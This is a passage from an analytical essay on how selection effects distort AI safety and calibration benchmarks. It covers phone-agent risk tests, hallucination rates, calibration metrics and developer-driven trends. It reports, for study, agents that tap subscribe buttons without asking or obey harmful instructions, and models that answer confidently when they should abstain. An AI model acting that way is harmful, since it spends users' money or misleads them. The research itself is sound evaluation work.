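The same problem affects agents, which can avoid doing harm because they are incompetent. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that operate smartphones. They collected 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 apps on Chinese Android phones and asked each model for its next action.

In one example, the user wants to download a song, but the app requires a paid subscription. Stopping to ask the user is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. If the agent taps some other part of the screen, it spends no money but shows no caution either. The researchers recorded this third outcome separately as a failure to do anything useful. They calculated conditional safety by dividing the number of safe actions by the total number of safe and unsafe actions.

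General ability, measured on 7,168 ordinary steps of phone use, had a Pearson correlation of 0.906 with the share of risky moments at which the model took any relevant action, safe or unsafe. This share measures competence, not safety. Ability had a correlation of only 0.239 with conditional safety.

The other correlations in the table come from recalculating the paper's published rates, for all eight models and without AutoGLM 9B, the least capable.

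| Measure | Correlation with ability, eight models | Without AutoGLM |
|---|---|---|
| Any relevant action | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| No unsafe action (safe actions plus failures) | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| Safe action | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Conditional safety | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Simple harm avoidance, in the second row, is uncorrelated with ability because of AutoGLM. It avoided unsafe actions in 90.5% of the moments, about as often as the best models, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in 71.5%.

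AutoGLM also accounts for the weak correlation (0.239) between ability and conditional safety. The correlation triples when AutoGLM is removed, even though this cuts the spread of ability scores roughly in half, which would normally weaken a correlation. With eight models, the standard error is also nearly 0.4, so 0.239 is poor evidence that ability and safe choices are unrelated.

A comparison of two models supports the researchers' point better. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same ability score, 53.0 and 52.8, though the researchers scored Claude's taps more leniently on the ability test. Claude's conditional safety was 88.0% and MobileAgent's was 31.4%, so ability doesn't guarantee safe choices, even if the two tend to go together.

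Conditional safety has its own selection problem, because each model acts at different moments. AutoGLM took a relevant action at 195 of the 684 moments in the main analysis. Eighty of these called for the user's confirmation, and it acted safely at every one. Another 95 involved harmful instructions, and it refused only 31. Its overall score of 66.7% is mostly an average of these two different results.

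The choice of moments can also change a score a great deal. At the 102 moments where the safe and unsafe actions were both taps on clearly separate parts of the screen, MobileAgent's conditional safety was 80.0%, compared with 31.4% overall, because its worst failures came from obeying harmful instructions. AutoGLM took no relevant action at any of these moments, so it had no conditional score.

An experiment gives more direct evidence that inability can look like safety. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.5, on 200 cases with the screenshots removed. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, so agents that couldn't see the screen would look safer if only harms were counted. But safe actions also fell, from about 52% to 19%, and the rate of failure to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

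The average ratio of safe actions to all relevant actions, or conditional safety, barely changed, from 80% to 82%. A measure of disposition should stay stable like this when researchers reduce only ability. But Kimi 2.5's conditional safety fell from 56% to 41%, while the other four models' scores rose slightly. The models also acted at fewer moments, and probably at easier ones, since they had only the text to work from.

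### Hallucination rates and the questions a model misses

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, uses a different condition. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, used an AI agent to generate 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. They told models to answer only if confident and otherwise to abstain. The hallucination rate is

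i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct answers and a the number of abstentions. Correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none.

When the test launched, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but had a rate of 26%. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions, and Haiku to about 22%. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), noted that larger models were more accurate but not always more reliable.

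Current figures vary just as widely. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in early November 2026, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68% of all the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Dividing that 22% by the 32% it didn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59% correct and 5% incorrect.

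These rates describe different sets of questions. A model that gets 68% right fails only the hardest third, while a model that gets 16% right also fails many moderately hard questions. Suppose two models both answer 500 easy questions correctly. The larger one also answers 300 moderately hard questions correctly, and neither can answer 200 very hard ones. When either model doesn't know the answer, it gives a wrong one to 40% of the moderately hard questions and 70% of the very hard ones.

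| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard questions missed | 300 | 0 |
| Very hard questions missed | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 260 | 140 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 26% | 14% |
| Hallucination rate | 52% | 70% |

The larger model makes about half as many false statements, yet its hallucination rate is 18 points higher. The bias could also favour the larger model. Models might recognise more easily that they can't answer a very hard question than a moderately hard one. If they gave wrong answers to 40% of the very hard questions and 70% of the moderately hard ones, the larger model's rate would be 40% and the smaller one's 58%.

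Comparing models only on questions that all of them missed would remove this difference, because every model would be scored on the same questions. Those questions would not represent the whole test. Outside researchers could try this comparison with the 600 of the original questions that Artificial Analysis has released.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In September 2026, before the change to v1.1, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, and that score would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the launch paper. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this but considered it a minor problem in practice because all of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

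Anyone who plots hallucination rates against general ability should also check whether the ability score includes the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. A correlation between the hallucination rate and that index is therefore partly a correlation of the rate with itself. The weight is small, but recalculating the index without the test would easily remove the overlap.

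### The case for and against conditional scores

Conditional scores are useful because they can separate disposition from ability. An agent that can't find the payment button needs better perception, while one that pays without asking needs better judgement. Harmlessness that comes from incompetence may disappear in the next model, so researchers forecasting the effect of scale shouldn't treat it as caution.

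The comparison is fairest when two models have similar ability. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test that draws its questions from a database of linked facts, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each correctly described 38.8% of its subjects. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. Among the questions each model didn't get right, the rates were 49% and 96%. Both models missed the same number of questions, so a difference in how hard those questions were is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

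Developers can also change this disposition without reducing a model's knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A score that counted only correct answers would not have shown this improvement.

MASK provides a smaller piece of evidence. The researchers used each model's choices between honest and dishonest outcomes to estimate how much it valued honesty, and found that models that valued honesty more lied less. The relationship was stronger when they left out examples where the model had no belief, as expected if those examples mostly add noise about what the model knows.

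The main objection to conditional scores is that they don't measure total harm. Someone who lets an agent use their phone cares how often it does something unsafe, whatever the reason. AutoGLM took unsafe actions at 9.5% of the risky moments and MobileAgent at 34.8%, so AutoGLM was less dangerous at those moments. A regulator judging current products may reasonably prefer the raw figure, provided it appears next to the failure rate.

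Whether an answer qualifies may depend on a model's disposition as well as its ability. In the phone study, Tang and colleagues changed the prompt so that agents could act without asking again when the user had already given permission. The models' abilities hadn't changed, but the share of cases in which the agent did nothing useful rose from 30.0% to 46.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 38.0% to 51.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, although it fell slightly for GPT-5.5. Of the 2,390 responses scored as failures, 98 were reasonable choices, such as asking the user for help when the answer key listed a tap. Counting these as safe lowered the correlation between ability and conditional safety from 0.24 to 0.19.

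If ability and caution both affect which answers count, scoring only those answers can produce collider bias. Suppose a weak model and a strong one are equally cautious. The weak model evades most difficult prompts, so its score covers mainly easy ones, where it does well. The strong model answers the difficult prompts too and makes some mistakes. The score would then fall with ability even though caution stayed the same.

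If researchers report every outcome as a share of all examples, readers can calculate whichever score suits their question. For MASK, the outcomes are lies, honest answers, evasions and missing beliefs. Readers can also set bounds on a score by counting the excluded answers as all safe or all unsafe. Scores on only the examples where every model has a belief would also show how much of a trend comes from changes in which examples are counted.

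Another option is to write questions that no model can answer. Every model is then scored on the same set, because greater knowledge no longer removes the easier questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) does this by asking about concepts that don't exist, though a model's willingness to describe an invented concept may differ from its willingness to guess at an obscure fact. Researchers still can't assume that every abstention is harmless. Of 64 responses that the *PhantomBench* researchers read in which models had declined to answer, 11 contained false claims about related concepts.

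## How selection changes calibration trends

Filtering for easier or harder questions changes how often a model is right but may hardly change its confidence. The model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy, then appears to change even though the model hasn't. Such filtering explains part of the disagreement among studies about whether larger models are better calibrated. Most of the rest comes from differences in what the researchers counted as confidence.

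### Three calibration scores

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here bin b holds n_b of the N answers, acc_b is the accuracy of the answers in that bin, and conf_b is their average confidence. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between acc_b and conf_b, so large gaps count for more.

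The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It does not use bins. Lower is better on all three scores.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 50 of them and gets 40 right, and 60% confident on the other 50 and gets 20 right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15 and the RMS error is about 0.16. The Brier score is 0.225, which splits into two parts:

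Brier = Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) × acc_b × (1 − acc_b)

The first part is the calibration term, 0.025 in this example, which equals the square of the RMS error. The second is the refinement term, 0.20 here, which measures how much right and wrong answers are mixed at the same confidence level. Its formula uses accuracies but not confidence values.

ECE is always at least as large as the gap between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy. The overall gap is the average of the gaps in the bins, but ECE averages their sizes regardless of direction, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another as it can in the overall gap. RMS error is at least as large as ECE, so the same minimum applies to it. If a model is 90% confident on average and right 30% of the time, both errors must be at least 0.6, however its confidence varies across questions.

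A model can have a low calibration error without being accurate or giving useful confidence scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong has a calibration error of zero if it gives every answer 0% confidence. Giving 0% confidence to answers that are all correct produces an error of 100%.

### The early evidence on size

In 2020, language models were badly calibrated on question answering. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki et al., 2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2, then among the largest public models, and found that the probabilities they gave their answers were often close to 0 or 1, whether or not the answers were right. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, photosynthesis, 0.00.

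Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues reported much better results for Anthropic's models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that calibration improved with size in almost all cases. They tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen option.

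The researchers chose the models and the format, but did not filter the tasks by score. They left out smaller models because those did poorly on many of the tests. If calibration improves steadily with size, leaving them out shortens the trend without biasing its slope. The format mattered more. Calibration was good when the prompt listed the options with letters. It was worse in BIG-bench's default format, and also when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. The trend therefore describes base models choosing between visible, concrete options.

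Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG-bench tasks. The models were less confident on hard tasks and about as well calibrated on them as on easy ones, so dropping the hard tasks should have had little effect on average calibration, though this isn't true of every way of measuring confidence.

### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

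In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues also compared chat models' accuracy on MMLU with their calibration. The correlation was 0.20 when they measured calibration by RMS error and 0.96 when they used the Brier score. For base models, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.99, and a separate comparison of image classifiers gave 0.15 and 0.99.

The refinement term explains the difference. If a model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly and always reports a as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is a(1 − a). That score improves from 0.25 to 0.09 as accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, with no change in calibration. Ren and colleagues concluded that the Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model but is misleading across models. The RMS results are less certain. With 26 chat models, a correlation of 0.20 is about one standard error from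 zero, so it is consistent with anything from no relationship to a moderate one.

The Brier score can also get worse as models improve. A perfectly calibrated model's score rises from about 0.05 to 0.25 as its accuracy a goes from 5% to 50%, because the product a(1 − a) is largest at 50%. When Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge whether their own computer programs were correct, Brier scores did not improve with size. Small models' programs almost always failed, so a model could score well just by rejecting them all. Calibration might therefore appear to get worse with scale in a study of only weak models and better in a study of only strong ones.

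Even the definition of the Brier score can change the direction of the trend. Some researchers score only the chosen answer, as above, and others average the squared errors over all the options. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models take a four-option test. One is right 25% of the time and the other 50%, and each splits its remaining probability evenly over the other options. The stronger model has a worse chosen-answer score than the weaker one (0.25 versus 0.19) but a better all-options score (0.17 versus 0.19).

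### Fixed confidence and rising accuracy

Chat models can also state their confidence in words or numbers, and these statements may not match the model's internal probabilities. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven chat models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to give an answer and a confidence score out of 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and a version of TruthfulQA with the options shuffled.

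Calibration generally improved with size because accuracy rose towards the models' stated confidence, not because larger models expressed more doubt. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 family in percentage points. Each sum of accuracy and ECE is the highest possible average confidence, because average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE.

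| Qwen2.5 model | ARC: accuracy | ARC: ECE | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7 | 49.7 | 83.4 | 22.4 | 63.1 | 85.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5 | 21.0 | 87.5 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 84.1 |
| 3 billion | 75.0 | 22.9 | 97.9 | 59.0 | 38.9 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 87.9 | 4.3 | 92.2 | 69.2 | 21.1 | 90.3 |
| 14 billion | 91.8 | 2.3 | 94.1 | 78.5 | 12.9 | 91.4 |

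From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on the science questions rises by 58 points and ECE falls by 47. Their sum rises by only 11 points, so in a set-up like this, ECE adds little information beyond accuracy.

A simple correction removes most of the trend. Shen used 200 questions from each test to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability of being right. On the remaining science questions, the correction cut the smallest Qwen model's ECE from 0.497 to 0.022. The largest model's ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.033, so model size made almost no difference after the correction.

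The larger Qwen models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. Shen measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. From the smallest to the largest model, it rose from 0.52 to 0.66 on the science questions and from 0.48 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA. This improvement is real but much smaller than the fall in ECE suggests, and it doesn't appear everywhere. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.51.

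Llama 3.2 1B has its own selection problem because its calibration error covers only the responses that contained a usable confidence score. The model often didn't follow the required format, and only about 72% of its responses contained such a score, compared with over 99% for the other ten models.

### A threshold that reverses the trend

If a model is equally confident on every task, dropping the tasks it does badly on also drops the tasks on which it is worst calibrated. Suppose two models are always 90% confident, and the larger one is more accurate on each of two tasks.

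| | Small model: accuracy | Small model: error | Large model: accuracy | Large model: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Task B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Average over both tasks** | | **0.375** | | **0.25** |
| **Average over tasks with accuracy of at least 0.5** | | **0.15** | | **0.25** |

Average calibration error over both tasks falls from 0.375 for the small model to 0.25 for the large one. Suppose a researcher excludes results with accuracy below 50% because they think such a score means the model can't really do the task. This leaves only task A for the small model but both tasks for the large one, so average error appears to rise from 0.15 to 0.25, although the large model is better calibrated on each task.

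The accuracy threshold selects on the outcome, calibration error, because with confidence fixed at 0.9, requiring accuracy of at least 0.5 is the same as requiring an error of at most 0.4. A model that improves just enough to pass on a new task adds an error close to that maximum to its average. Applying the filter to whole tasks instead of separate results would avoid the reversal. If the researcher dropped task B for both models, error would fall from 0.15 to 0.10, which is the right direction, though a smaller change.

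Shen did not use such a threshold, but the published figures show what effect one would have had. The table gives ECE averaged over the two tests for neighbouring sizes in each family.

| Models compared | All results | Only results with accuracy of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B → Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 → 0.28 | 0.24 → 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.21 → 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 4B → 12B | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.22 → 0.17 |

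The Llama models show the same reversal as the invented example. The larger model has a lower error on both tests, but the filter gives it a higher average error than the smaller one. This reversal depends on a narrow margin, because the 8B model scored 50.7% on TruthfulQA. With a threshold of 51%, the filter would have kept only the science questions for both models, and the larger one would have had the lower average error. In Qwen2.5, the filter turns a flat trend into a clear decline in calibration, and in Gemma 3 it hides most of the improvement.

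### Humanity's Last Exam

Filters can also keep the questions that models get wrong, which is a form of adversarial filtering. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science, the humanities and other subjects. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. When the test came out, every model Phan and colleagues tested had an RMS calibration error above 70%. In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reported that most models were still above that level.

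Part of this error follows from how the organisers built the test. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident on each of 1,000 draft questions and gets 800 right. On a test made from the 200 it missed, it would have an accuracy of zero and a calibration error of 80 percentage points. On the other 800, it would look underconfident by 20 points.

The filter can explain only a limited amount of calibration error. A calibrated model is usually less confident on the questions it misses than on the rest. Some algebra shows that its RMS calibration error on its own mistakes can exceed 70% only if it answered more than 70% of the draft questions correctly. The share of drafts that a model got right would therefore show whether the filter alone could account for its score. A high error is better evidence of overconfidence for newer models that weren't used in the filtering, although they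 may share some of the older models' mistakes.

The low starting accuracy also makes a dramatic improvement in measured calibration likely. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) reports that the best models' accuracy on the test rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of the test's release. A model that is always 90% confident has a calibration error of 85% when it is right 5% of the time, and 30% when it is right 60% of the time. A chart of these errors would look like rapid progress in self-knowledge, even if no model had become more willing to express doubt.

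Faulty questions also add to the error. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the whole test with help from models. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer key had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues also found a strong association between a model's confidence and faults in the question or answer key. This makes sense if models were often confident in correct answers that the answer key counted as wrong.

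If the models' average confidence stayed the same after the repairs, the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink by the same 7 to 10 points. That is a small part of an error above 70%, but it could affect comparisons between models, because wrong answer keys lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores.

### Questions on which three models agree

Hager and colleagues wanted to compare models of different sizes without differences in accuracy affecting the comparison. They measured confidence with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal state to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

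The researchers compared model sizes using only the questions that all three models answered correctly (780) or all three answered incorrectly (656), so every model had an accuracy of 54.3%. The Brier score still got worse with each step up in size. The researchers suggested that overconfidence on hard questions may grow with scale.

The main results, from all the questions, show the opposite trend.

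| Model | Accuracy | Brier score, probe before the answer | Brier score, probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 0.552 | 0.423 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 0.453 | 0.387 |
| Phi-4 14B | 68.0% | 0.219 | 0.265 |

It was reasonable to equalize accuracy, since the Brier score depends so heavily on it, but the filter did this by removing mostly mistakes from the weakest model and mostly correct answers from the strongest. This raised Llama's accuracy by 18 points and lowered Phi-4's by 14, without changing the probes' estimates for each question.

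Keeping only the questions that two models both get right or both get wrong can create a calibration trend between equally overconfident models. Suppose a small model is 60% confident and right on 400 of 1,000 questions, and a large one is 90% confident and right on 700, including all 400 that the small model got right. Each is overconfident by 20 points. The filter keeps 700 questions, 400 that both got right and 300 that both got wrong, so both models now have an accuracy of 57%. On this filtered set, the small model is overconfident by 3 points and the large one by 33. The large model's Brier score is better than the small model's on the full set (0.25 against 0.28) but worse on the filtered set (0.35 against 0.25).

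Something similar probably happened in the study. For the probes that read a model's state after the answer, average confidence is at most the model's accuracy plus its ECE, which is 82% for Llama, 93% for Gemma and 94% for Phi-4. If each probe always gave that maximum as its confidence, the Brier scores at 54.3% accuracy would be about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.41. Hager and colleagues describe the same pattern, a large rise from Llama to Gemma and a smaller one from Gemma to Phi-4. The calculation doesn't reproduce the pattern for the probes that read the model's state before the answer, so it may be only part of the explanation.

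The filtered result shows that the larger models' probes were too confident on questions that all three models missed, but it is weak evidence about scale. The three models come from three developers, so differences in training could also explain the result. Even if the scores were unrelated to size, they would rise in order of size one time in six. Hager and colleagues acknowledged that they had only three models and that the filter probably kept only the easiest and hardest questions.

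### Calibration without stated confidence

Two studies from late 2025 measured calibration in ways that make model size look much less important. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the reference answer. They ran over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

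Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at nearly every size, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. Small models gave varied answers to questions they couldn't answer correctly, so their measured confidence was appropriately low on those questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how base models learn. Training rewards a model for giving realistic probabilities to the text that comes next. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability elsewhere would reduce its prediction error, and training should make such an easy improvement. Their argument requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, but not that the model is large or accurate.

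The same theory predicts when calibration can fail. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident, because they couldn't predict their final answers before reasoning. Many chat models were overconfident, because later training rewards preferred answers rather than realistic probabilities. Ren and colleagues also found that RMS error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the problem in Anthropic's chat models with a single adjustment that made all their probabilities less extreme. A set of small base models and large chat models could therefore make calibration appear to worsen with size, even if chat training caused the difference.

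For the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what follows mathematically from their measure. On that measure, an overconfident model's error is highest when it puts all its probability on one answer, and the error then equals one minus its accuracy. The maximum possible error therefore falls as accuracy rises. The researchers sorted these set-ups into overconfident and underconfident groups after seeing the results, so trends within the groups are less reliable than the result for base models.

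*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured a kind of calibration that doesn't depend on right or wrong answers. A model is entropy calibrated if its average uncertainty while writing its own text equals its average surprise at text written by people. As base models write longer text, their uncertainty keeps growing and the writing becomes less coherent. For encyclopedia articles and stories, the gap between the two averages was roughly proportional to model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have a gap only about 11% smaller. For computer code, the power was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would roughly halve the gap.

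Cao and colleagues suggest that this happens because ordinary text contains endless rare words and ideas. A model may produce something that appeared only once in its training data, having learned little about what should follow. Training on more data makes some rare items familiar but also introduces new ones. In a simplified version of this theory, the probability of such a failure falls very slowly with more data for text, and faster for code, which has fewer rare items. For the stories, the theory predicts that error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.10, so cutting the error to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much data.

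The trend also depends on the choice of models. On the two kinds of text, the older Pythia and Llama 2 families showed almost no improvement with size. In the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the power was about −0.13, so the gap shrank by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in model size. Cao and colleagues suspect that changes in training data explain the difference.

### What counts as confidence

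Several of these results are compatible because the researchers measured different quantities.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Type of model | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Probability of the chosen letter with accuracy | Base | Improves with size |
| Shen | Stated confidence with accuracy | Chat | Improves as accuracy rises |
| Hager and colleagues | A probe's estimate with each outcome (Brier score) | Chat | Improves on all questions, worsens on filtered ones |
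| Nakkiran and colleagues | Agreement among sampled answers with accuracy | Base, answering directly | No link with accuracy |
| Cao and colleagues | Uncertainty while writing with surprise at human text | Base | Improves very slowly for text, faster for code |

Qwen2.5 models appear in three of the studies. In Shen's study, the chat models' ECE on science questions fell from about 0.50 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.02 at 14 billion. Nakkiran and colleagues included base models of the same sizes and found that calibration did not depend on size among base models that answered directly. Cao and colleagues found that calibration improved slowly with size in text and faster in code. No filter explains these differences. The tasks and the training stage also varied, so we can't tell from these studies how much is due to the measure of confidence alone.

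The contrast between Kadavath's and Nakkiran's base models is harder to explain. Small models may favour particular answer letters, as the small Pythia models did, which can make them confident for reasons unrelated to the answer itself. Open-ended questions avoid this problem. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by measuring both kinds of calibration on the same models and questions.

How much a filter can distort a trend also depends on the calibration measure. An accuracy threshold for tasks can easily reverse a trend in the calibration of stated confidence, because calibration error falls by about as much as accuracy rises. The threshold should matter much less for base models' probabilities, since calibration error was unrelated to accuracy both across BIG-bench tasks and across Nakkiran's models. It can't affect entropy calibration, because that is measured on text with no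 correct answers and so no accuracy to filter by.

Selecting questions by whether a model got them right can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a model is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident, removing some of its mistakes makes it look underconfident, and removing some of its correct answers makes it look overconfident. Selecting questions by the model's confidence is much safer. Dropping every answer below 50% confidence changes the mix of questions, but a calibrated model is still right on 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence.

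## Trends drawn from small or uneven sets of models

Twenty models usually provide less evidence than twenty independent observations would, because several may come from one developer and share its training data, methods and safety policies. Developers also differ in model size and in how much safety work they do, so a difference between developers can look like an effect of scale.

### Why related models count for less

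Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and 71 on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models on HELM both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

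Even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer fairly often, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the Hugging Face models agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and another 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even across companies and architectures. Strong models from ten different companies may therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

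Models from different companies can be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) confirmed that Mistral AI's Miqu-70B is related to Meta's Llama 2 70B. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees of models from the text they produce and uses the distances between models to predict benchmark scores. Linguists have the same difficulty with languages that share an ancestor. They often give each language family its own baseline, but *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that this captures only part of the dependence between languages, because it ignores that some languages in a family are more closely related than others.

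A standard formula for grouped data gives the cost of this dependence. If each developer contributes m models, sharing a developer multiplies the variance of a fitted slope by

1 + (m − 1)·a·b

where a is the share of the variance in model size that lies between developers, and b is the same share for the safety scores' scatter around the trend line. With 20 models from five developers and both shares at one half, the multiplier is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75. The 20 models are then worth about 11 independent ones, and the standard error of a correlation near zero rises from 0.23 to 0.30. If both shares were 1, the 20 models would be worth only five. If every developer offered the same range of sizes, a would be about zero and the slope would lose almost no precision.

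Collecting more answers from each model doesn't make up for having few models. In the Gemini audit, the effect of size on sycophancy changed direction between generations, and *The Granularity Gap* reports both differences as significant at p < 0.001. The analysis used thousands of responses, so it is good evidence that these models differ, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size because each generation had only a few models.

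### When the mix of developers makes the trend

Pooling models from different developers can reverse a scaling trend, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. For example, each developer's larger models could be less safe than its smaller ones, yet larger models could look safer in the pooled data because the developers with larger models also do more safety work.

| Developer | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Safety scores |
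|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 10 | 40, 35, 30 |
| B | 10, 30, 100 | 60, 55, 50 |
| C | 100, 300, 1,000 | 80, 75, 70 |

Within each developer, safety falls by 10 points for every tenfold increase in size. Across all nine models it rises by 14 points, with a correlation of 0.76. The pooled slope is a weighted average:

pooled slope = w × slope between developers + (1 − w) × slope within developers

The weight w is the share of the variance in size that lies between developers, 0.8 in this case. The developers' averages rise by 20 points per tenfold increase in size, and the slope within developers is −10, so the pooled slope is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14. A customer choosing among the nine models can reasonably expect a larger one to be safer, but the pooled slope does not show that making a model larger makes it safer. Even the slope within developers may not be the effect of size, since a developer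 can train its large and small models differently.

Studies that compare developers often find large gaps. *SAGE* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 2 models were the safest it tested and that the Mistral and Phi-3 families were much less safe, with no apparent trend by size. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. Claude models responded unethically to 13.5% of them on average, and Llama 3 models to 80.7%. The tests are too different to compare directly, but Meta's models ranked at opposite ends, which suggests that a developer's models don't all have the same level of safety.

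Among 46 open models in the robot study, larger models tended to commit fewer violations (a correlation of −0.36). To check whether the mix of developers had created this trend, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a statistical model that gave each model family its own baseline. A one-standard-deviation increase in log size still went with about 10 percentage points fewer violations, and a release date one standard deviation later went with 13 points fewer. Once the statistical model included size and date, the families' baselines hardly differed.

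This is reasonable evidence that the mix of developers did not produce the trend. However, the analysis had only four families, and Nakao and Takemoto called the result on baselines "suggestive rather than conclusive". The open models are also closely related, since 14 of them are medical versions of other models.

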